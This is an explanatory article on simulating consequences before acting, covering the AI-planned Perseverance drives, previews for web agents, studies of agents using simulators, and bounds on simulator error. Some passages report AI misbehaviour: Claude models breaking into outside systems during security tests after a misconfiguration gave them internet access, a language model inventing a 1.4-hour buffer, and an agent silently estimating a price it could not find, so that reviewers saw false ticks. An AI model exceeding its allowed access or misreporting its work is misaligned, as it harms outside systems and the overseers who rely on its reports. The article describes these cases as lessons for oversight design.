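| Is the slope too steep? | Elevation model made from orbit | Measured tilt |
| Is a rock in the way? | Orbital images for large rocks, rover images for the first stretch | Map built from the rover's cameras |
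| Will the ground hold the wheels? | Its appearance, and experience of similar ground | Measured slip |

The twin's results are strong evidence only for the first row, because for the other three they can be no better than the terrain data.

Neither account mentions simulating a second route for comparison. The engineers seem to have checked and edited only one plan, without the part of a look-ahead check that tests whether another option would be better.

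*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does make such comparisons, though only for a simulated mission modelled on NASA's VIPER lunar rover. The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites and reach its exit point, and drilling takes 16.5 of those hours. A search program finds a route that takes 20.15 hours, not counting detours to survey more ground. Scientists can then ask a language model to rerun the planner with changes. Adding two places to visit raises the time to 21.7 hours, while one alternative order of the sites takes 24.45 hours and misses the deadline.

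The tool can also repeat a plan with random variations in speed. The original route finished on time in 199 of 200 runs. These runs help in judging the schedule, but they treat wheel slip only as lost time and don't include the possibility that the rover gets permanently stuck. The scientists would also have to check the explanations they receive. In the better of two set-ups, 90.9% of the answers were faithful to the planner's output. In the other, the language model made up a 1.4-hour buffer that was not in any tool's output.

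### Ground that looks firm

In 2009 Spirit, an earlier NASA rover, drove into soft sand. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* (2026) reports that months of effort failed to free it and that it eventually lost power there. The danger of soft sand is hard to model because it depends on how well the soil holds together under a wheel. Orbital images show what the surface looks like and elevation data show its slope, but neither measures the soil's strength, so planners have to infer it from past experience with similar-looking ground.

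The usual measure of the trouble is slip:

$$s=1-\frac{\text{distance the rover moves}}{\text{distance its wheels roll}}$$

At zero slip the rover moves exactly as far as its wheels roll, and at 100% they spin on the spot.

In the autumn of 2024, Perseverance's human planners misjudged a slope on a route they had planned without AI. Summerland Trail rose at 15 to 20 degrees and looked much like soil that rovers had crossed before, so the team expected an easy climb. Maimone and colleagues report that the soil was far looser than expected and that many drives stopped early, even after the team raised the permitted slip. The planners then noticed exposed rocks on the northern side of the hill, which suggested better grip. They drove the rover there backwards and across the slope, and it reached the top. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94% on slopes of around 20 degrees, so 100 metres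 of rolling moved the rover less than 6 metres, and the scientists gave up on that target.

A simulator can show how much the decision depends on the missing soil measurement, though it can't supply the measurement itself. Suppose planners can cross 60 metres of smooth slope or take a 90-metre detour over rocky ground. To cover a distance $d$ with slip $s$, the wheels have to roll $d/(1-s)$. With 10% slip on both routes, they roll 67 metres on the direct route and 100 on the detour. If slip on the detour stays at 10%, the direct route requires more rolling once its own slip passes 40%, because $60/(1-0.4)=100$, and at 94% slip it requires a kilometre.

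A single roll-out at 10% slip would have favoured the direct route. The stress test gives the planners a slip threshold to debate. If similar-looking slopes have sometimes produced 50% slip, the planners have good reason to take the detour, even though their best guess for this slope is much lower.

### What the rover can correct on the way

During a drive, the rover's navigation software can correct some of the plan's mistakes. It builds a height map from pairs of camera images and compares possible paths as the rover moves. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* reconstructs this process for 10 December, showing the paths available at each moment. The software cannot plan far ahead because it has only the rover's own view, whereas a plan made from orbital images can avoid a boulder field 200 metres away. But the software can steer around rocks too small to show in those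 images.

NASA's map of the 10 December drive marks Claude's planned route, the route the rover took, and the keep-in zones within which the rover's software could choose its own path. NASA describes the two routes as matching very closely. The rover was free to deviate inside the zones but hardly did, so Claude's waypoints probably ran through ground with few obstacles.

The match is weaker evidence about the simulator, because the rover can steer back towards its route if it slides. It measures its movement by comparing successive images, a method called visual odometry. A simulator that assumed 5% slip when the true figure was 25% could therefore still predict the right path. To find such an error, engineers would have to compare the predicted slip, driving time and motor loads with the recorded ones. The published accounts of the December drives don't include this comparison.

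On-board navigation gives less protection against soft ground than against rocks. *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) points out that planning from the shape of the terrain does not fully capture the risk of slipping. The software allows for slip by enlarging the area around each wheel when it checks for collisions, according to a paper quoted by IFLScience. That helps if the rover slides sideways towards a rock, but not if it sinks. Visual odometry can detect excessive slip and end the drive, but only after the wheels have reached the loose soil. Stopping early can still save the rover, even if a day is lost. On Summerland Trail, it left the planners free to try another way up.

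This protection can fail too. In late 2024 Perseverance crossed 75 metres of ground so featureless that visual odometry often had nothing to track, and two drives stopped. For the third, the planners switched off the usual protection and required one successful measurement every 20 metres. They could not predict how much the rover would slip, so they chose a distance that would limit the harm. By its design specifications, the rover can free itself even after its wheels have turned for 20 metres without moving it forward. The ground had also proved firm.

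To follow waypoints drawn on an orbital map, the rover also needs an accurate estimate of its position on that map. In a narrow corridor between sand ripples, an error of a couple of metres could put its wheels in the sand. On 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive, Perseverance corrected its own position estimate by matching its camera images to a stored orbital map. JPL developed this ability so that a single plan could cover a kilometre-scale drive.

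### Since December 2025

Neither JPL nor Anthropic appears to have announced another drive planned by Claude. NASA (2026) reports that on 11 October Perseverance passed the record for the longest distance driven on another world. That month's news about AI on the rover concerned a different system, on-board software that reschedules the rover's activities on the spot, which Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) describe in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that the software has raised scientific productivity by more than 10%.

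President Trump's February 2026 order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products may have interrupted the work with Claude. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) listed the Mars drive among the uses affected. NASA said it would meet the order's six-month deadline, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, which names two NASA chatbots but not rover planning. A judge later permanently barred the government from enforcing the ban, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*, but the ruling does not require any agency to use Claude.

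The record consists of two successful drives, which are far too few to establish a failure rate. If one drive in five failed, two in a row would still succeed 64% of the time. Both drives followed routes that engineers had reviewed and corrected, so nobody knows how the rover would have fared in that narrow corridor on Claude's original waypoints.

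## Software agents: previewing consequences on the web and in games

Rover planners review a whole drive before they send it, but people who let a software agent book flights or fill a shopping cart usually review much less at a time. The agent works step by step and stops at certain points for approval. At those points, the user sees the next click or payment but not its consequences.

### Approving one step at a time

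Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool for overseeing an agent that operates a web browser, gives users more control than most such tools. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes how users can edit the agent's plan before it starts and take over the browser at any moment. The agent must also ask before it does anything irreversible.

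These controls help only if the user recognises a bad step, and the harm may not appear until later. For example, a cheap flight with a short connection looks fine on an approval screen. He and Lim argue that these users have to imagine the consequences themselves, which is tiring and often inaccurate when early decisions limit later ones.

### Several futures instead of one proposal

A March 2026 proposal, "simulation-in-the-loop", would let the user check simulated futures in advance, with the agent labeling each one with its main risks and drawbacks.

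In one example, a user is planning a trip through several cities. The agent prefers path A, a cheap option with a one-hour layover. This looks reasonable on its own, but the preview shows that the short connection carries a 30% risk of delay. It also shows path B, a later flight with a longer layover, which costs $50 more and doesn't have that risk. Path D goes to a different airport, an option the user had not considered.

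Suppose the 30% is the chance of missing the connection. If $p$ is that chance, $c$ the extra price of the safer flight and $M$ what a missed connection would cost the traveller, the safer flight is worth buying on average when

$$p\,M>c,\qquad\text{so}\qquad M>\frac{50}{0.3}\approx \$167$$

If the true risk is only 10%, the threshold rises to $500. A traveller who would lose $300 by missing the connection should therefore choose B at a 30% risk and A at 10%. The 30% figure is an illustration, and the preview is useful only if somebody can estimate the risk reasonably well.

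He and Lim identify three design choices: depth (how far ahead the preview looks), breadth (how many futures it shows) and level of detail. A longer preview can reveal a missed hotel check-in, but its errors accumulate and the user has more to read. Showing only one future hides the alternatives, while showing a dozen may overwhelm the user, and four nearly identical flights add little. Running a piece of code gives precise results but takes time, whereas a language model can sketch the outcome quickly but may leave out something important.

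The number of possible futures also multiplies with each step. With four options at each of three steps, there are $4^3=64$, so a program has to pick the few that the user sees. He and Lim want it to favour futures with real trade-offs or hidden risks. That is sensible, but it gives the program considerable influence over the decision, because the user cannot choose a flight that it has removed.

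He and Lim also expect users to discover preferences they had not stated, as with the second airport. Their paper is a proposal without a user study, so it does not show that previews lead to better choices. The closest evidence comes from studies of people reviewing agents' plans and finished work.

### What people miss when they review an agent's work

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people to work with an agent on six everyday tasks, including flight booking and credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and carried it out step by step in a simulated environment. The researchers varied how involved participants were in each stage.

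Participation helped people repair imperfect plans and fix mistakes during execution. But it did not help them judge when to trust the result, and the researchers suspect that plausible plans misled them. It also required more mental effort, lowered people's confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plan worse.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how people miss errors, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, Magentic-UI had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common reason, in six attempts, was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them arrived at the correct figure.

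The second study tested three ways to summarise a finished task. The table shows how often people correctly judged answers that were wrong.

| Summary | Correct judgements of wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 65% |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake easy, because the sequence of steps can be sensible even when the agent carried out one of them badly. The ranking is tentative because each summary came with different tasks.

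For the third study, the team built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the usual record of actions and screenshots. With the new interface, participants who found an error took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the usual record, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the old one. A clearer display may increase the over-reliance that also worries control-room researchers.

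One likely reason is that the checklist was based on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. A preview would have the same weakness if the agent that recommends a flight also describes what will happen next. It would be safer to take the prediction from a separate source and list its assumptions, which participants in the second study particularly liked.

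Participants in all these studies judged a single plan or a finished answer. None compared simulated alternatives, so the studies identify problems that a preview must avoid but do not test previews.

### Where the predictions come from

Grid operators can calculate how a switching action will change the currents. Software agents have no equation for predicting the next page of an airline's website, so they use several other methods.

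The most faithful way to preview an action is to try it in a copy of the environment and then discard the copy. This is easy with a game and feasible with a company's own software, but rarely possible with someone else's website, because the user cannot copy the servers behind it. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of prediction tools for agents, notes that online services are hard to replicate in bulk. It also notes that web agents can submit, delete or send things by mistake, and that these mistakes are often hard to undo. Previews would therefore be most valuable on the sites that are hardest to copy.

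Code can also run only the relevant part of an environment, for example by applying the rules of a game, calculating the motion of a robot arm or executing a command in an isolated folder. Another option is to store a map of the pages an agent has visited, recording which page followed each click. Using the map requires no access to the site's servers, but it shows the site as it was during the visit, so a "Buy" button that led to a confirmation page last week may lead to a "sold out" page today.

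Finally, a language model can guess the consequences of an action. This is possible for almost any task, including ones with no copy, rules or records to work from. He and Lim warn that the model may invent details, omit important dependencies or be too optimistic. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* adds that confidently wrong predictions can be worse than none. For example, a traveller with no estimate might look up how often the first flight runs late, but one who sees "2% risk" probably won't.

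### How WebATLAS looks ahead

Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *WebATLAS*, use a stored map so that their agent does not have to rely on a language model's guesses about the next page. The agent, developed largely at Amazon, works as follows:

1. Before the agent receives any task, several exploring agents wander around the website. For each action, they record the page before it, the action and the page after it.
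2. A language model summarises what changed and which new actions became available. It also notes the site's rules, such as the date format a form accepts.
3. When a task arrives, a planner divides it into smaller goals.
4. At each step, a component called the actor proposes several candidate actions. The program looks up the page that followed each one in the map, and repeats the process from there for a fixed number of steps, $D$.
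5. A second component, the critic, scores each simulated path for progress, risk and the chance of recovering from a mistake. The agent then carries out the first action of the best path.
6. If the real page differs too much from the predicted one, the planner revises the plan.

The critic's score for a path $\tau$ is $V(\tau)$. The program reduces it for each step whose result is uncertain:

$$\tilde V(\tau)=V(\tau)\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau}\bigl(1-U(s,a)\bigr)$$

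$U(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about what action $a$ does on page $s$, from 0 to 1. Suppose one path scores 0.9 but its two steps have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.4. Its adjusted score is $0.9\times0.9\times0.6=0.49$. A second path that scores 0.7, with uncertainties of 0.05 and 0.1, has an adjusted score of 0.60, so the agent prefers it. The adjustment makes the agent cautious about unfamiliar pages. It also penalizes long paths, since ten steps with an uncertainty of 0.1 each reduce a score by about 65%.

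If the map has no entry for an action, the program returns a generic placeholder. The simulated path can continue, but with no real information about that page.

Cheng and colleagues tested the agent on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks such as counting recent orders in a shop's administration pages or changing a profile on the code-sharing site GitLab. The best previously published agent in their comparison, Plan-and-Act, completed 53.9%. They also tested parts of their own system, starting from an existing agent called AgentOccam:

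| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| AgentOccam | 47.9% |
| With a map of raw web pages | 44.8% |
| With a map of summarised pages | 57.4% |
| With a planner but no map | 50.9% |
| WebATLAS: summarised map, planner and look-ahead | 63.0% |

The raw map made the agent slightly worse, while the summarised map improved it by almost 10 percentage points. This supports He and Lim's point that more detail is not always better. The tests don't isolate the effect of look-ahead, because no version combined the summarised map with the planner but left out look-ahead. The last gain, from 57.4% to 63.0%, may therefore come from the planner, from look-ahead, or from the two together.

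The map also has a gap where users most need a warning, because it contains only actions that an explorer has taken. To record what "Place order" does, an explorer has to place an order. This is harmless on a test site, but on a real site the explorers would either buy things or leave the purchase button unexplored.

WebATLAS does not show users the paths it searches. A preview for users could use the same stored pages, with the placeholders clearly marked as unknown.

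### Leaving the agent to decide when to simulate

A good simulator helps only if someone uses it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) studied how well agents use a simulator by giving them an exact copy of the environment, which ruled out simulator error. They tested nine models, all able to process images and text, on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into holes, finding an object in a 3D room, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

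Each model worked under three conditions. In the first, it had no information about the simulator and could only take real actions. In the second, it could choose at each turn to try its actions in the copy or carry them out. In the third, its instructions required a simulation before every real action. The table gives average success over the four tasks and the share of episodes in which the model simulated at least once under the second condition.

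| Model | Used the optional simulator | Success without simulator | Success with optional simulator | Success with forced simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
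| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Optional access to simulation made six of the nine models worse. Only the two GPT-5 models improved, by one or two percentage points, which could be chance because the team ran each episode once. Every model did worse when forced to simulate than it did without simulation.

Usage ranged from 7% of episodes to nearly all of them. The study's headline figure of under 1% comes from separate tests in which some models answered questions about pictures. Qian and colleagues put the misuse of predicted roll-outs at about 15%. In the agentic tasks, models often repeated themselves in loops or kept replanning without making progress. Episodes with more simulations succeeded less often, but this does not prove that simulating caused the failures, since models may simulate more on hard tasks.

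In one of the better results, GPT-5's success rate on the frozen lake rose from 77% to 89% when it had the option of using the simulator. In 19% of episodes it succeeded only with the simulator available, and in 6% only without it. But it used the simulator in only 20% of episodes, fewer than the 25% whose outcome changed, so the simulations can't explain all of the changes.

Forced simulation also left models fewer turns to act, because the published algorithm counts each simulation as a step, just like a real action, and episodes ended after 15 turns. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o-mini made about 14 simulation calls in an average navigation episode, and its success on that task fell from 26% to 5%. Part of that drop comes from the lost turns, which an operator would not lose if they could simulate while the real system waits.

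The study tested models from 2025 or earlier and left out Claude and Gemini, so its percentages are a poor guide to agents in late 2026. A finding that may hold for longer is that models tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, which can strengthen a wrong belief. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possibilities and comparing them.

### Letting code simulate every option

In an October 2026 study, *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues did almost exactly that in a different setting. They tested Jev, a commercial model that gives each option on a list a probability without writing out any reasoning. They used ALFWorld, a text game about household chores in which the player picks a command at each step.

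One task is to put a clean butter knife in a drawer. At one point Jev is holding an unwashed knife and has 42 commands to choose from. On its own, it gives a 60% probability to going to the drawer, which the task mentions, and 17% to going to the sink.

The researchers then had ordinary code run every available command in a copy of the game before each decision. Next to each command, Jev could read the text the game would print and any new commands that would become possible. For the sink, these now included cleaning the knife. Jev's probability for the sink rose to 83%, and for the drawer it fell to 7%.

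The effect on whole games was large:

| Player | Games solved, out of 134 |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 1 |
| Word-matching rule, with the full preview | 18 |
| Jev alone | 42 |
| Jev, with the game's next text | 79 |
| Jev, with the next text and newly possible commands | 116 |

A repeat of the three Jev conditions gave 39, 84 and 117, so the gains were not limited to one run. The increase from 79 to 116 shows how much the choice of information matters. On arrival at the sink, the game prints only what is lying there, such as a lettuce, which gives no reason to go. Showing the command that becomes possible there gives a reason without simulating a second step.

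The word-matching rule picks the option that shares the most words with the task. Even with the same full preview, it solved only 18 games, so a full preview is not enough if the chooser cannot judge what it shows.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues found that Jev's failures probably came from having to predict and choose at the same time. The test used small strategy games, where the best move depends on what a rational opponent will do. In games where the move with the highest average payoff was wrong, Jev chose correctly only 33% of the time. When the researchers asked it in a separate call what the opponent would do, it was right 90% of the time. When they wrote its own prediction into the next question, it chose correctly 94% of the time. He and Lim suspect that people who approve an agent's steps have a similar problem, but Jev's result is not evidence about people.

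In the same test, when Jev's prediction of the opponent was wrong, it played the best response to that wrong prediction in 24 of 26 cases. It treated the prediction as a fact, so a faulty simulator would probably have misled it just as much.

The previews took about three seconds per decision, compared with 0.4 seconds for Jev's choice. They covered only one command ahead. With 42 commands at every step, previewing two ahead would take $42^2=1{,}764$ runs for the second step alone. The study also covers only one model.

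### Why the two experiments came out differently

Both experiments used exact copies, so simulator quality does not explain the contrast. Forcing models to simulate does not explain it either, because Qian and colleagues also did this and their models did worse.

A more likely explanation is who chose what to simulate. Qian's models had to come up with actions to test, decide when they had tested enough, and then act. Jev did not have to do any of this, because the code had already tested every command. Qian's models also received up to three images per simulation, mixed into a growing history of real and simulated events, while Jev received one line of text beside each option, which made the alternatives easy to compare. Finally, previewing a command in ALFWorld did not use up one of Jev's turns.

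The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison cannot show how much each of these features contributed. Running the same model on the same game under both designs would test this. Until someone does, it seems wise for a tool to simulate the whole shortlist automatically rather than wait for the agent or the user to ask for a preview. On the open web, the tool would first need a reasonable shortlist, because a web page does not come with a complete list of sensible actions.

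### Keeping rehearsal apart from live action

A preview must not change the real system. In Qian's experiment, the model's own output determined whether an action went to the copy or to the real environment. A mix-up wastes a turn in a game, but with a bank account it could send a payment that the user only wanted to preview.

Yang and colleagues' program previewed each command in a new process with its own copy of the game. It ran the command there, returned the resulting text and closed the process. To check that previews did not affect the real game, they ran a random player twice with the same random numbers, once with previews and once without. The player made the same moves and got the same results both times.

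Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. An agent that has been told it is in a simulation can therefore still affect real systems unless its connection to them is cut.

A web agent's rehearsal should have no working passwords or payment details and no way to submit a form to the live site. After the user approves an action, a separate program that the rehearsal cannot call should carry it out. A completely isolated flight preview would soon go out of date because it couldn't get current fares and seats. The rehearsal could receive that information through a read-only connection, but designers would need to check each site, because on some sites selecting a seat reserves it for several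 minutes.

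## How simulator error limits what a look-ahead check can show

A software agent can sometimes rehearse in an exact copy of the game or program it will act on, but nobody can exactly copy a power grid, a patient or a Martian slope. Roll-outs in those fields use a model that is wrong to some degree. Small errors at each step build up over a roll-out, and choosing the candidate with the best simulated result favours those that the errors make look better than they are. Both effects can be calculated under simple assumptions.

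### How error builds up over a roll-out

The usual measure of a simulator's error is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the simulated and real probabilities of any event in the next step, such as "a line trips". Suppose this distance is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state and for every action.

Now imagine running the simulator and the real system side by side from the same state, with their random outcomes matched as often as the two sets of probabilities allow. After one step they are in the same state with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If they are, the policy chooses the same action in both, and they match again with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. After $H$ steps they have stayed identical with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^H$. A failure can occur in one run and not the other only if the runs have separated, so

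$$|p_{\text{real}}-p_{\text{sim}}|\;\le\;1-(1-\varepsilon)^H$$

where $p$ is the probability of a failure within $H$ steps. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $H=12$, the right-hand side is $1-0.886$, or 11.4 percentage points. On a grid with five-minute steps, that is one hour of operation.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, apply the same idea to total reward. Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. The reward at step $t$ depends on a state reached after $t$ transitions, so its expected value is wrong by at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, which is never more than $t\varepsilon$. Adding up steps 0 to $H-1$ gives

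$$|Q_{\text{real}}-Q_{\text{sim}}|\;\le\;H-\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon H(H-1)}{2}$$

For the same hour of operation, the exact bound is 0.64 and the simpler bound on the right is 0.66, out of a possible total of 12. Lobel and Parr's symbol for the error equals twice the $\varepsilon$ used here. The table shows both bounds for other horizons, with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and five-minute steps.

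| Horizon | Steps | Error in failure probability | Error in total reward, exact bound | Error in total reward, simple bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 | 3.0 points | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 hour | 12 | 11.4 points | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 6 hours | 72 | 51.5 points | 20.5 | 25.6 |
| 1 day | 288 | 94.5 points | 193.5 | 413.3 |

Over a day, the simple bound exceeds 288, the maximum possible reward. It is too large because it adds a new error at every step, even for runs that have already diverged.

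A real system can reach the exact bound. Suppose a relay has a 1% chance of tripping at each step and the simulator omits the relay, much as the planning models before the 2011 blackout left out equipment. Over 12 steps, the simulated failure rate is zero and the real one is 11.4%. Better mathematics therefore cannot shrink the bound. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from how engineers train the simulator.

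The 1% is only an illustration. Engineers would struggle to measure a real figure because it has to hold for every state and action, including ones the real system has never visited. Total variation can also treat a tiny error in a physical quantity as a large one. If a simulator predicts with certainty that a line will be loaded to 0.960 and the true figure is 0.961, the distance is 1, the maximum, although the difference wouldn't matter to an operator. The formulas are more useful for showing how fast error can grow with the horizon than for estimating a particular simulator's error. Errors may also cancel, in which case the simulator does much better than its worst case.

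### When the error changes the ranking

An operator mostly needs to know which candidate is better. If the two scores can each be wrong by up to 0.64, in opposite directions, a candidate that leads by less than 1.28 in simulation might actually be worse. Errors that affect both scores equally don't change the ranking. If the demand forecast is 2% too low for both switching plans, for example, the better plan may well stay ahead.

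*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a simulator "exploitable" if it ranks one policy above another that performs better in reality. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, for example by changing the probability of each action a little, every imperfect simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies in their true order or all policies score the same. Restricting the choice to nearly optimal policies does not prevent these reversals.

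An operator's shortlist is finite, so the theorem does not mean that any given list contains a reversal. The paper found no simple condition that rules one out either. But it does limit the size of the reversals. Call a reversal serious if the simulator prefers the wrong policy by more than $c$ and reality prefers the right one by more than $c$. With rewards from 0 to 1, serious reversals are impossible up to a horizon of

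$$H_{\text{safe}}=\frac{(1+c)+\sqrt{(1-c)^2+4c/\varepsilon}}{2}$$

Horizon here means the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that shrinks the reward at each further step. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $c=1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Cutting the simulator's error to a quarter, 0.0025, raises it to only 21, so the error must shrink by a much larger factor than the horizon grows.

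### Choosing a horizon

These results favour short roll-outs, but a short roll-out can miss harm that appears later. Holding the train looked like a good idea until the roll-out reached the single-track line. A designer has to weigh the risk of missing such harm against the error that a longer roll-out adds.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues showed in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015) that planning over a shorter horizon can give better decisions even when computing time is unlimited. They generated 1,000 small decision problems, each with 10 states and two actions, and estimated a model of each from 5 to 50 short recorded runs. They then computed the best policy in the estimated model for different discount factors and tested it in the true problem, where the discount factor of 0.99 gave an effective horizon of 100 steps. On average, planning with a much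 smaller discount factor, and so a shorter horizon, produced the policies that did best in the true problem. The best planning horizon grew with more data.

Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, which means fitting a model so closely to its data that it reproduces chance patterns in them. If only the immediate reward counts, the next state doesn't matter, so errors in the predicted transitions can't change the choice. As the horizon lengthens, more policies could come out best under some set of transitions, so there are more ways for chance errors in the data to make the wrong policy look best.

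The same thing happened with an accurate simulator and too few roll-outs. In a test problem about a rover collecting rocks, a tree search did best at a medium depth, and that depth increased as the researchers raised the number of roll-outs from 5,000 to 100,000. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) gives theoretical support for short horizons when the decision-maker sees only part of the system's state, as is normal for control room operators who cannot see rooftop solar panels.

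A look-ahead check can also fail because it looks too few steps ahead, even when the simulator is exact. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) used a learned model to plan the movements of a simulated robot arm. The planner looked five steps ahead and preferred actions whose predicted result came closest to a target. To separate the effect of the short horizon from model error, the researchers also ran the planner with the real simulator, whose predictions are exact. With the real simulator, the planner succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was twenty. With the learned model, it succeeded 40% of the time at twenty steps, so almost all of the failures at that distance came from the short horizon. A predictor 81 times larger didn't extend the useful range.

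The scoring rule was part of the problem, because a five-step score penalises an arm for moving away from its target, which it often has to do to get into position for a grasp. Thirty-step roll-outs raised the success rate on whole tasks from 30% to 52%, or to 47% when both planners had the same amount of computation. Giving the five-step planner nearby intermediate targets from an expert's demonstration raised it to 76%. Operators could do something similar by judging a short roll-out on whether it leaves the system in a good position, as well as on the KPIs so far.

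### A bound with a value estimate at the end

That is also the purpose of ending a roll-out early and adding an estimate of how good the last state is. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, bound the loss from doing this with an imperfect simulator. If $J^*$ is the expected total reward of the best possible policy and $J_H$ that of a policy that looks $H$ steps ahead at every decision, then

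$$J^*-J_H\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\epsilon_v\right],\qquad C=\epsilon_m\left(R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}t\,\gamma^t+H\gamma^H V_{\max}\right)$$

Here $\epsilon_m$ is the simulator's error in total variation, $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error in the value estimate, and $\epsilon_p$ is the loss from an incomplete search for the best plan. $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward at one step, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest value a state can have. The value estimate's error is multiplied by $\gamma^H$, so its contribution shrinks as the roll-out gets longer.

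The table uses $\gamma=0.9$, $R_{\max}=1$, $\epsilon_m=0.01$, $\epsilon_v=1$ and a perfect search. With this discount factor and maximum reward, no policy can collect more than 10 in total discounted reward.

| Horizon | Loss bound if $V_{\max}=10$ | Loss bound if $V_{\max}=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 19.8 | 18.4 |
| 5 steps | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 20 steps | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 50 steps | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The one-step figures exceed 10, so they guarantee nothing. In the middle column, a longer horizon always lowers the bound. When $V_{\max}$ takes its highest possible value, $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the simulator's contribution to the bound simplifies to $2\gamma\epsilon_m R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, which does not depend on $H$, because a single wrong step can put the roll-out in a state whose estimated value is wrong by the full 10. In the right-hand column, the final state can matter less, so a short roll-out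 limits the effect of simulator error, and the bound is lowest at around 20 steps.

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that looking ahead helps when the value estimate is less reliable than the simulator. *Look Before Leap* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for simulators that also output uncertainty estimates. Designers cannot determine how far to look ahead from either result, because the best horizon depends on errors that nobody knows exactly.

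The best horizon has to be found by experiment. *HaM-World* (2026) tested several horizons on four control tasks with a learned model, and the best was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. Compared with the usual setting of 6 steps, planning with 20 took more than three times as long, and results on three of the four tasks fell by 8.8% to 85.8%. The robot arm, by contrast, still benefited from 30 steps, so a horizon that works for one system is a poor guide to another.

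Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing the horizon by holding back part of the recorded data, building a second model from it, and using that model to test the decisions each horizon produces. In their experiments, this did almost as well as the best fixed horizon for each amount of data. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each state, shorter where the model's errors accumulate faster. A dispatching tool could similarly look an hour ahead on a quiet evening and 15 minutes ahead in a snowstorm.

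A designer should test a simulator at the horizon the operator will use, because accurate one-step predictions don't guarantee good longer plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a model that plans movement between two rooms. The version with the smallest one-step error was the worst planner for distant goals. The study can't establish why, because it compared only three versions, which also differed in how much history they used.

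### Why the winner looks better than it is

Even a simulator that is right on average will mislead an operator who always picks the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect. Let $v_i$ be the true value of candidate $i$ and $\tilde v_i$ an estimate that is correct on average. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest estimate and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

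$$\tilde v_w-v_w\;\ge\;\tilde v_w-v_b\;\ge\;\tilde v_b-v_b$$

The first step holds because no candidate is truly better than $b$, and the second because no estimate is higher than that of $w$. The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the amount by which the winner's estimate exceeds its true value, averages zero or more.

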